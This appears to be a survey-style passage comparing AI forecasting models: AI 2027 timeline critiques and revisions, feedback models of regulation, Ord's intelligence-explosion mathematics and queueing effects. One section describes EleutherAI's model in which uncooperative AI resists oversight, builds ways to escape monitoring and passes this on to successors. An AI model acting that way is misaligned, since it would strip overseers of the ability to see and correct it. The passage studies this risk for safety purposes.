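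Some of the write-up did not match the code. The group's preferred method began by forecasting when AI would match the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the code used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those dates. titotal had called the write-up's description a falsehood but withdrew the word because a table in the write-up did list the entered dates. titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast had not come from any version of the model. Lifland compared the graph with real simulation runs and agreed that it was unrepresentative.

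The most general objection was that METR's 11 data points were not enough to identify the right curve. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each, and both matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each based on a plausible argument about which data to trust, and got dates for the superhuman coder that ranged from less than a year away to never.

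Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and invited critics to build something better. They first wrote that the critique would not move their median much, but later changed this to say it might.

The two sides also disagreed about what a flawed model is good for. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on this one and recommended plans that would work across a wide range of outcomes. One commenter asked which less flawed model people should use instead. Another thought the model might be good enough to show that an early date should not be dismissed, but not to justify moving a large share of charitable money into preparing for 2027. That distinction seems right. Most of titotal's own six curves reach a superhuman coder within ten years, which supports taking early dates seriously, but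 their dates vary far too much to support planning around one year.

### Later dates from a new model

With median settings, the new model the group released in December 2025 forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, whereas the old model's superexponential curve had given January 2027. The group attributed about two years of this five-year difference to a weaker effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model's builders had unknowingly assumed that software progress never gets harder, which amounts to setting β to zero in the Jones equation. The old model also included larger speedups from AI in the years before full coding automation, partly because of a bug.

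Another year came from treating compute for experiments as an input to research, which the old model left out. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added a year, and so did new parameter estimates. Roughly three of the five years came from changes to the equations, although part of that was a bug fix rather than a new view of how AI develops. The whole shift was only three and a quarter years when measured against the old model's exponential curve, which gave September 2028.

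Lifland already distrusted the old model, and his own median was 2030 when the model's was December 2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of substantial errors in news reports about the new model. To reduce confusion, the group also changed the default settings on its website from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's. A returning visitor would have seen an earlier forecast, although neither the model nor the evidence had changed.

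The next revision, in April 2026, moved the dates earlier without changing the equations. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used METR's revised time horizon data and added results for three new AI models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This last change is a judgement about the threshold, which time horizon measurements cannot check.

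| Revision | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | New equations |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 | New data and parameter values |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder in November 2027 | Automated Coder in January 2030 | Two new ways to set the threshold |
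| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

### One parameter and 21 years

The 21-year range that Kwa of METR found, from 2028 to 2049, comes from varying a single setting in the new model, which controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. To see why the range is so wide, suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 0.9, 1 or 1.1 times as long as the one before it. The first three doublings then take 12, 13.5 or 15 months, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. But going from a 15-minute time horizon to a 10-year one takes about 3, 6 or 14 years. It is therefore hard to tell from recent measurements which curve is right, even though the choice largely determines the date. Kokotajlo similarly found that switching to a plain exponential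 in his own settings moved the Automated Coder forecast from 2029 to 2034.

Kwa suspected that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this setting, and suggested that more direct measures, such as uplift, would give tighter estimates. The group came to share some of these doubts. In August 2026 it acknowledged that an Automated Coder might not correspond to any finite time horizon, and added two other ways to set the threshold.

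### Uplift and revenue

The new method that the group prefers uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speedup, so the benefit is uplift minus one, and the simplest version of the method assumes that this benefit grows exponentially. It needs only three numbers, the current uplift u₀, the doubling time d and the uplift at which the milestone arrives:

uplift after t months = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

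Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of 5 months. The benefit, which is the uplift minus 1, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Adding 21 months to August 2026 gives May 2028, the same date that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives for the Automated Coder.

The shape of the curve matters much less here. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would fall from 21 months to 18, because just over four doublings remain. For the time horizon, the same change cut the wait to reach a 10-year threshold from 73 months to 37.

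The result depends heavily on how much AI speeds up programmers today. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With an uplift of 1.04 and Kokotajlo's other two values, the milestone is more than three and a half years away. With an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's surveys, it is about nine months away.

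Those surveys are a weak basis for a trend. The earlier figure, 1.25, is a median among staff selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, whereas the later one is a geometric mean. The group expects employees to overestimate their uplift, but points out that the growth rate would still be roughly right if the bias were constant. However, a change in who answers or how the answers are averaged would distort the growth rate.

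The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI company's annual revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The forecasters then guess what a company's revenue would be when it first develops an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project concedes that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers.

### Do three matching answers count as three?

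Kokotajlo became more confident in his forecast when the three methods agreed. He says he guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied. The group admits that its forecasters may still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had looked at results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

Even without that bias, the three answers would not be independent, because they share an underlying model and one person chose all the thresholds. Averaging three estimates with equally large, uncorrelated errors reduces the typical error to 58% of that of a single estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to 93%, so the second and third estimates add little. The correlation here is unknown, but there is good reason to think it is high.

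Forecasts from different people vary more. In August 2026, the three forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the original timelines forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the group's own forecasters did. The matching anchors are a useful consistency check, since a large mismatch would have revealed a problem with at least one of them, but they are weak evidence that the date is right.

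### How the scenario has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this to about 75% in July, and in August their group gave a range of 70% to 90%. The estimate depends on how the predictions are aggregated. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while taking predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Part of the later rise may reflect changes in method, since the August assessment dropped some older predictions.

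The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well. So did its prediction that Chinese models would be about six months behind, since one analysis put the gap at about seven months. Its prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects appears to have been wrong, and its largest numerical error was in forecasting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

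Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the AI 2027 scenario's time horizon was more than 110 times the one at either company. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark were too high by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If these comparisons are fair, the scenario was much further off on real tasks than its overall grade suggests.

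Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies mostly expected faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off. AI 2027 ran somewhat too fast and its timelines model had serious faults, but it was still closer to events than many cautious forecasts.

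### The November 2026 revision

In February, the group estimated that uplift, AI's effect on the speed of progress, was at 17% of the value the scenario predicted, one of the scenario's worst results. In November, the group concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was now making the company's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put uplift five months ahead of the scenario.

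All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Once it exists, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In the August model, a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 had a probability below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. The group responded by keeping only the simulation runs that showed this speedup. In those runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.

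This kind of filtering updates the parameter values but keeps the same equations. When a model assigns a probability of less than 4% to something that then happens, its users should also become more suspicious of its structure. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's structure but reached no firm conclusion. They also made several simpler extrapolations without the full model, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations support an early date better than the filtered runs do, although several depend on data from Anthropic.

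Many other forecasters revised their dates after the same report, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, so their agreement also comes largely from one source. The return to 2027 is also little evidence that the April 2025 equations were right, because they produced early dates by leaving out diminishing returns and the need for compute.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later often think that progress will stall after that research is automated, for example because data from other fields are slow to collect. METR's report has no bearing on this later stage, so the group's forecast for white-collar work still depends on how its model represents that stage.

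In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued into November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist questions whether AI caused the acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and few people credited AI assistance. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later, which could be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning.

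If so, the filtered runs are the wrong ones, because they assume that AI caused the speedup. An extrapolation of Anthropic's recent pace could still hold, since it doesn't depend on the cause. A one-time gain would leave Anthropic improving at its new, faster rate in 2027, while a feedback loop strong enough to overcome diminishing returns would keep raising that rate.

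## Feedback models of public reaction and regulation

The takeoff forecasts above leave out any reaction to AI from the public or governments. Classic system dynamics represents such reactions as feedback loops. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when better AI attracts investment that pays for still better AI. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as when harm from AI provokes regulation that slows AI down.

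Balancing loops often act late. According to American Scientist (2012), Forrester's early work on companies attributed waves of hiring and layoffs to managers who responded too late or too strongly to changes in sales. Regulators who take years to respond could similarly let AI overshoot a safe level.

### A model of pausing AI

In *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (June 2026), WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues described a model they built at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The model has three layers. The "reality" layer contains the technical and market forces that drive AI development. These feed into "perception", which covers present harms and future risks. Perception feeds into "response", where lobbying, activism and public concern shape regulation, which in turn affects reality.

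| Loop | How it works |
|---|---|
| Capability (reinforcing) | Each advance brings better tools and more investment, which speed up the next advance |
| Safety research (balancing) | More capable AI helps safety researchers, but also gives them more powerful systems to control |
| Public grievance (balancing) | Harms and loss of control anger the public, which leads to limits on AI |
| Political influence (both) | Activists speed up regulation, while companies that profit from AI pay for lobbying against it |

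The team began by writing plain-English stories about cause and effect. Some members checked the stories against published research while others drew them as maps, and the team then turned the maps into equations. Every quantity runs from 0 to 1. For AI capability, 1 means full AGI, at which point many of the model's assumptions no longer hold, so the model can't describe a takeoff. The common scale keeps the arithmetic simple, but there is no agreed way to measure whether public grievance is 0.4 or 0.6.

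WillPetillo and colleagues concede that smoothly changing quantities represent some of their subject poorly. The harms that anger the public are often headline accidents, which happen at unpredictable times, but the model uses an average incident rate instead. One major accident every five years becomes a fifth of an accident each year, so public anger in the model stays low throughout instead of surging after the accident. Models that treat accidents as events occurring at random times avoid this problem.

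The team's main finding is that a warning passes through many steps before it becomes regulation, and each step adds delay and weakens the response. If each of five steps passes on 70% of the pressure it receives, only 17% reaches the end. Removing one step raises this to 24%. The team therefore thinks modest transparency laws could matter a great deal if they help governments react sooner. A step can also amplify the pressure, for instance if the public overreacts to an accident or politicians do more than voters demand. Companies can weaken the pressure by making voluntary commitments that forestall binding rules, or by redefining "safety" to mean low-stakes problems.

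### How fast restraint has to grow

The team also built a much smaller model with just two stocks, AI capacity and a limiter that restrains it. Capacity levels off only if the gap between them turns into new restraint faster than capacity accelerates. A simple pair of equations reproduces this result:

dC/dt = a (C − L)

dL/dt = b (C − L)

Here C is capacity, L is the limiter, a is the rate at which capacity accelerates and b is the rate at which the gap becomes restraint. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap grows at rate a − b, so the outcome depends on b/a. In this invented example, capacity starts at 10, the limiter starts at 0 and a is 0.5 per year.

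| Ratio b/a | The gap | Capacity after 10 years | Capacity after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Grows exponentially | 234 | 2,958 |
| 1 | Stays the same, so capacity grows in a straight line | 60 | 110 |
| 2 | Shrinks towards zero, so capacity levels off | 19.9 | 20 |

WillPetillo and colleagues note that the other quantities, such as the starting capacity, change the scale of the graph but not its shape. The scale still matters if AI becomes dangerous at a particular level of capacity, because restraint that prevails only narrowly could let capacity grow far past that level before it levels off. In the example, capacity levels off at 20 with a ratio of 2, at 110 with a ratio of 1.1, and at 510 with a ratio of 1.02.

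A delay in society's reaction matters even more. Suppose the ratio is 2, but restraint responds to the gap as it was two years earlier, and neither capacity nor restraint ever falls. Capacity then levels off at about 58 instead of 20. With a six-year delay, it never levels off. The simple rule about the ratio holds only if society reacts at once, but the main lesson of the larger model is that society reacts slowly.

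### The objection about false precision

Critics of system dynamics have long objected that putting numbers on poorly understood concepts makes them look settled. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that building their model made the concepts look less settled to them. They became uncomfortable with assumptions they hadn't noticed until they had to make them exact enough to calculate with, and their list of known unknowns grew. They regard the causal diagram as the real product and the simulated curves mainly as a consistency check.

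That is a good reason to build such a model, but a weaker reason to show its curves to policymakers, who haven't been through the same process. When a run gave a result the team found implausible, they reconsidered the logic behind it, so the curves can't provide independent support for the team's views. The team also didn't run a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the settings systematically to see which results hold. They cite limits of time and software and call it the natural next step. Until someone does it, a policymaker who moves a slider can't tell whether the result reflects the feedback loops or an arbitrary choice of numbers elsewhere in the model.

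### EleutherAI's model of losing control

A 2026 model from the AI research group EleutherAI, built mainly by David Johnston, addresses the narrower question of whether the AI systems that build future AI will remain cooperative with human oversight. The model divides AI labour into two pools. Cooperative AI improves oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same, while uncooperative AI resists oversight and passes on that tendency. People and cooperative AI also produce some uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, but the model includes no leakage in the other direction.

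Two further stocks determine how much misbehaviour developers can see. If m is the stock of monitoring methods and e is the stock of ways to escape them, developers observe a fraction m/(m + e) of all misbehaviour, and they can fix only what they have observed. Uncooperative AI adds to e on purpose, but e also grows because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch.

Once AI does nearly all the work, the output of new uncooperative labour is

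F_u = (1 − f)(k q_c + r q_u)

where q_c and q_u are the cooperative and uncooperative shares of AI labour, f is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have fixed, k is the leakage rate, and r is how well uncooperative AI reproduces itself compared with cooperative AI. EleutherAI's central values are 0.062 for k and 1 for r. The uncooperative share then settles at about 25%. At that level, its equations imply that developers observe about 34% of misbehaviour and have fixed about 19%. Uncooperative output is 0.81 × (0.062 × 0.75 + 0.25), or about 0.24. Total output is about 0.96, because some fixes destroy work, so the uncooperative share of new output is again 25%.

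EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats anything above 10% as high-risk. Roughly halving leakage, about tripling monitoring, or fixing known problems six times as fast would each bring the share below 10%. Even extremely fast fixing would leave it at about 8%, because developers must first discover the problems.

These results rest on weak data. Published tests suggest that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of AI work. EleutherAI assumes that developers see half of all misbehaviour, which makes the true rate 5%, but thinks the share they see could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The model also treats all misbehaviour as self-propagating, which is a bigger problem because most of today's is not. EleutherAI expects this to change, but if only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5%, so changing this assumption affects the result more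 than the policies do.

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour rather than by the calendar, so a fast takeoff follows the same path as a slow one in less calendar time. This holds only if monitoring and fixing speed up along with AI. Legislation probably would not speed up in this way, so a version that included new laws would need to track calendar time.

### What an early warning would have to measure

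EleutherAI hopes that models like this could eventually give early warning of a loss of control. It tested a simple signal, whether observed misbehaviour is higher than today, on simulated futures, 35% of which end well. When AI contributes as much labour as people do, the chance of a good outcome is 60% if misbehaviour is no higher than today and 29% if it is higher. When AI contributes five times as much labour as people do, those chances are 79% and 22%.

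A low level of observed misbehaviour can still be misleading. For every simulated future that ends well, another ends badly with observed misbehaviour that stays within two percentage points of the first. This is a problem for warning systems that start from visible incidents, such as the one in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, which defines its lowest warning level as normal operation with no observed indicators. Gradual failures are the hardest to notice. By contrast, a sudden rise in uncooperative AI would usually show up in the data for a while, because the new systems need time to develop ways of hiding.

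The most important quantity to measure is the true rate of misbehaviour. EleutherAI proposes applying each new generation of audits to old AI models. If the first audit finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of tasks, and later audits of the same model find 3.5%, then 4.5%, before the rate levels off at 5%, developers could conclude that the first audit caught half of the misbehaviour. They would need to keep old models, audit tools and records of how they used the models. The estimate also arrives late, so developers would have to extrapolate it to their newest systems.

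Anthropic's published audits offer some support, since newer versions of the audits tend to give the same AI model a worse score. But Anthropic also changed the AI judges that assign the scores, so stricter marking could explain part of the difference.

An early warning system would also need to measure how effectively misbehaviour spreads from one generation of AI to the next, much as epidemiologists estimate how many people each patient infects. The most important unknown, according to EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, is how this spread changes once misbehaviour no longer depends on human help. No single experiment could determine this, because it depends on the best strategy that uncooperative AI finds in the real world.

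### World3 as a long-run test

EleutherAI defends simple models of complicated systems by citing epidemic curves and climate models. World3, the system dynamics model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), is a less reassuring precedent. Donella Meadows and colleagues developed it from an earlier world model that Forrester sketched after a 1970 meeting of the Club of Rome, an informal group interested in global problems. The book sold 10 million copies, according to American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament*.

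World3 simulates population, food, industrial output, pollution and nonrenewable resources from 1900 to 2100. Population and industrial capital grow through reinforcing loops until pollution and shortages of land and resources curb their growth. Because these effects come late, the simulated world overshoots its limits and collapses. In the original standard run, as Resilience describes it, industrial output begins to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

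The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's earlier model in "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (1973). He made a similar case against World3 and its 1992 update in *Lethal Model 2* (1992). He argued that the modellers had invented equations instead of building on existing research, and had not estimated how people behave from economic data. He also argued that World3 left out two ways in which economies respond to scarcity, which are substituting plentiful inputs for scarce ones and continuing to improve technology. When copper runs short, for example, its price rises, so buyers use less of it and switch to other materials. Better technology lets people produce more from the same resources.

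Nordhaus showed how much this matters with a small growth model. Output per person rises if

h > 0.2n + 0.1μ

where h is the yearly rate of technological progress, n is population growth and μ is the share of remaining resources used each year. The weights come from the roles of land, resources and other inputs in production. With n at 1% and μ at 0.5%, technology needs to improve by only 0.25% a year, whereas developed countries had historically managed 1% to 2%. With no progress at all, living standards in this model fall by about 27% over a century. With 1% progress, they rise about two and a half times.

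The modellers maintained that their result was robust. They said in 1972 that they had used the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case, and in 1992 that collapse was by far the most common outcome in thousands of runs. Nordhaus objected that these runs didn't vary the assumptions that caused the collapse. For instance, if resource use grows by 3% a year, doubling the stock makes it last at most 23 years longer. Thousands of runs that omit the same responses are no better evidence of robustness than thousands of Monte Carlo draws from one model structure.

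Forrester and two colleagues published a reply to Nordhaus in 1974. In an interview in *On Growth* (Oltmans, 1974), Forrester also agreed that hostile reviews came largely from misunderstanding or an unwillingness to face the issues. Ugo Bardi, a later defender writing for Resilience, argues that economists underestimate the risk of a crash because they are trained to expect smooth change. Wendy Allen's RAND paper, *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (1975), was closer to the critics and concluded that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated how suitable their model was.

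Nordhaus did not claim to have ruled out collapse. Prices can signal that a resource is running out but can't create more of it, so an economy that depends on an irreplaceable resource could still decline. Nordhaus thought this question had to be settled by evidence about substitution and technology, not by either side's equations. In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he also credited the modellers with making explicit and quantitative what people had understood only vaguely. WillPetillo and colleagues make much the same case for their own model.

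Later comparisons with data have been more favourable to World3 than Nordhaus was. Graham Turner found that events had most closely followed a scenario that ends in collapse. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared newer data with four scenarios, two of which fitted closely, as Resilience reports. One ends in industrial and population collapse. In the other, which assumes rapid technological progress, industry declines but population stabilises. The data fit both because the two scenarios hadn't yet diverged much, so the match is little help in predicting which outcome will follow.

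Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted World3's parameters to fit the data better. The recalibrated model still collapses, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. This answers the complaint that the numbers were badly chosen, but not the complaint about structure, because the equations stayed the same. In later versions of World3, technology can improve in response to shortages and pollution, but only if the modeller switches this on.

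AI safety has no close equivalent of the price of copper, which rises automatically when copper is scarce, so governments and developers have to respond when AI systems become harder to control. Nordhaus reported in 1992 that environmental economists were developing a similar view of growth. They thought it more likely to founder on problems like this, where markets fail and governments may lack the will to act, than on a shortage of resources. A modeller therefore has to include the response explicitly. WillPetillo and colleagues do so, but nobody has measured the response strengths they use. EleutherAI holds policy fixed. On its central path, its equations imply that observed misbehaviour rises from 2.5% of AI work to about 8.5%, while developers devote no more of their effort to monitoring. Some reaction seems likely well before then, so the 25% figure is best read as the result if nobody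 reacts.

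## Models in which progress comes in steps and events

In the feedback equations described so far, every small improvement takes effect immediately. AI companies improve their systems in steps, because they have to train and test a new model before it can help build the next one. Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this difference can determine whether growth in a mathematical model ever reaches infinity.

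### Smooth and stepwise growth

Suppose capability A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square:

dA/dt = A², which gives A = 1/(1 − t)

Capability reaches 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinity at time 1. In the stepwise version, each trip around the feedback loop takes one unit of time and adds A² at the end:

A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n²

The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. It outgrows every exponential curve, but capability stays finite at every date because each value is the previous value plus its square. At time 1, when the smooth curve reaches infinity, the stepwise value is 2.

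On the smooth curve, each gain immediately starts producing further gains, so infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into one unit of time. In the stepwise version, only one round fits. Ord gets the same result from a smooth equation with a fixed delay, in which growth depends on capability at an earlier time. The delay therefore keeps growth finite, whether or not progress comes in jumps.

Finite growth can still be extremely fast. If each step takes six months, the sequence passes ten trillion after three years, and a real process would hit some limit well before that. With two-year steps, this growth takes 12 years. For most practical purposes, the length of a step matters more than whether the curve stays finite.

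### Generation time

Ord calls the time that one trip around the loop takes the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Let T_n be the length of the nth trip and ΔA_n the capability gained on it. Ord proves that growth is singular, meaning that capability reaches infinity at a finite date, if and only if

ΣT_n is finite and ΣΔA_n is infinite

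Capability passes every level by a fixed date if and only if the trip lengths add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity. If the trip lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and since each gain is finite, so is their total by then. If the gains add up to a finite number, capability never rises by more than that number, however many trips there are.

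Trips that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on take a total time of 1, but if they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows slowly without limit. Singular growth is also impossible if the generation time never falls below some minimum, no matter how much each trip adds.

One of Ord's comparisons shows how sharp the dividing line is. In one system, the nth trip takes time 1/n and multiplies capability by an enormous factor, 2^A. In another, the nth trip takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds just 1/n to capability. Only the second system reaches infinity at a finite date.

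The result is less alarming when trips are converted into years. If the first trip takes a year, the second system needs about a century to reach infinity. A million trips take 14.4 years in the first system and 13.5 in the second. By then the first system's capability is a number too large to write out, while the second's has risen by about 14. The theorem classifies systems by their eventual behaviour, which may be a poor guide to which system is more dangerous over the next decade.

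Generation time also differs from doubling time, the measure behind the AI 2027 curves. Even if every trip around the loop takes the same time, doubling times can shrink towards zero because each trip adds more. Growth is then superexponential but not singular. In the usual equations, where growth depends on a power of A, any growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord considers superexponential growth without a singularity the default once the loop takes time.

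### Solomonoff's shrinking steps

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop with shrinking steps in 1985. Computer speeds had been doubling regularly. Suppose AI takes over the research that keeps them doubling, and the AI itself runs on the faster computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The total is

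2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if their speeds don't grow exponentially. They take about 3.3 years if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but forever if it is only n times as fast.

Real chips need factories, and each improvement has taken more researchers and more money than the last. Setting a minimum doubling time in the model removes the singularity. The table gives computer speed as a multiple of the starting speed for some invented minimum doubling times, counting only completed doublings.

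| Shortest possible doubling time | After 4 years | After 5 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64 | 262,144 | About 1.1 billion |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 | 8,192 |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| 1 year | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Once the doubling time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential. No singularity occurs with any of the four minimums, but after six years the one-month and one-year cases differ by a factor of more than 30 million.

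AI could speed up the training of its successors, but Ord expects training time to reach some limit eventually. Other loops take anywhere from seconds, to redesign the software around a model, to decades, to develop a new way of making chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the rest of the system improves too.

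Ord therefore thinks an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Progress starts at a human-speed exponential rate, accelerates as AI shortens the loop, and settles into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter. It then levels off near some limit on capability.

### Why measurements may not settle the question

No measurement over a limited period can prove that growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future path. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the pattern continues, capability follows roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It rises about 1,300-fold in the first year but never reaches a singularity.

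The apparent shape of progress also depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. A logarithmic scale can make superexponential growth look ordinary, but it can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity grows without bound in finite time, so does its logarithm.

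Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. A system that completes 90% of its tasks fails once in 10 tasks on average, and one that completes 99.9% fails once in 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between failures is infinite, but this only shows that the system is reliable at those tasks. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite time horizon could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

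A capability curve that heads towards infinity is thus weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Ord also warns against being reassured by the absence of such a curve. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Events, queues and shared computers

Ord's equations describe one loop, but an AI company runs many processes at once, each with its own timing. Discrete-event simulation can represent these processes separately.

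The program keeps a list of future events in chronological order. It takes the earliest one, moves the clock to that time, updates the state of the system and adds any resulting events to the list. Suppose an experiment is due to finish on Tuesday and a training run on Friday. The clock jumps to Tuesday, and the program frees the experiment's chips, starts the next experiment in line and schedules its finish for Thursday. The clock then jumps to Thursday.

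Processes interact mainly by competing for shared resources. In the software that Ucar and colleagues describe, a resource has a limited capacity and a queue. The order in which a program handles simultaneous events can matter. If one job releases a machine at the same instant that another requests it, and there is no room to wait, a program that handles the request first will wrongly turn the new job away.

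Their demonstration simulates a workshop with ten machines and five operatives. On average, eight machines and 3.5 operatives are busy, and about one job is waiting for a machine. The queue forms because jobs arrive irregularly and take varying amounts of time. A model that used only the averages would show spare capacity and no queue.

The same effect could slow AI research. As an illustration, suppose a computing cluster runs one experiment at a time, experiments arrive at random, and each needs a week on average, with durations that vary widely (an exponential distribution). The average time from submitting an experiment to getting its result is

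1 week / (1 − load)

where the load is the fraction of time the cluster is busy. That gives 2 weeks at 50% load, 10 weeks at 90% and 20 weeks at 95%.

Raising the load from 50% to 95% means running 1.9 times as many experiments, but each takes ten times as long to return a result. AI that writes experiment code faster could therefore lengthen the research loop, unless the company also buys chips or submits fewer experiments. The tenfold increase depends on arrivals and run times being random. If experiments arrived at regular intervals and each took exactly a week, none would wait at any load below 100%.

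### An unfinished simulation of AI research

Eli Lifland coded a model of the experiment process in early 2024 but had not found time to explore it in detail (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025, *Takeoff Forecast*). *Pseudocode for the model* appears to describe it, and the design is close to a discrete-event simulation.

The model has ten research teams and a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. Each experiment has its own random times for design, software planning, programming, running and analysis, and a factor by which it is expected to improve algorithmic efficiency. The clock moves forward whenever a team finishes a piece of work. When a team analyses a result, efficiency rises, which increases effective compute and speeds up all later work except running experiments.

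Research taste can be represented as the number of experiments a team chooses from. A team with taste T considers T randomly drawn experiments and picks the one with the highest expected improvement per unit of working time. On average, the best of T random draws ranks above a fraction T/(T + 1) of the pool. Raising taste from 1 to 4 therefore moves the average choice from the 50th percentile to the 80th, while raising it from 9 to 19 moves it only from the 90th to the 95th. The value of the second increase depends on how much better the very best experiments are than other good ones.

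The model also makes ideas harder to find without using an exponent like β in the Jones equation, because teams use up the best experiments and leave worse ones. This makes diminishing returns easier to picture, but the modeler still has to decide what the pool of experiments contains. According to the document, the constants were chosen to make the median run without automation look reasonably accurate. Teams never compete for chips. Each can run up to three experiments at once, so the model has no queue like the one in the cluster example.

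### Waiting for a training run

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added the wait for retraining to its model by explicitly simulating the leading AI's training run. This made the model's predicted takeoff somewhat slower. It also lets the group estimate how policies that reduce the compute available for AI development would affect takeoff.

The delay mainly affects fast takeoffs. Suppose, for example, that a company does three-month training runs back to back, each using the latest algorithms available at its start. The AI doing the research then always uses algorithms that are three to six months old. If efficiency doubles every year, the latest algorithms are only 1.2 to 1.4 times as efficient as the ones in use. If efficiency doubles every month, they are 8 to 64 times as efficient, and the research workforce gets none of that benefit until the next run finishes.

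A company could reduce the delay with shorter training runs or with improvements that need no retraining. Both would probably become more attractive as takeoff sped up, so a model with a fixed three-month run would overestimate the delay.

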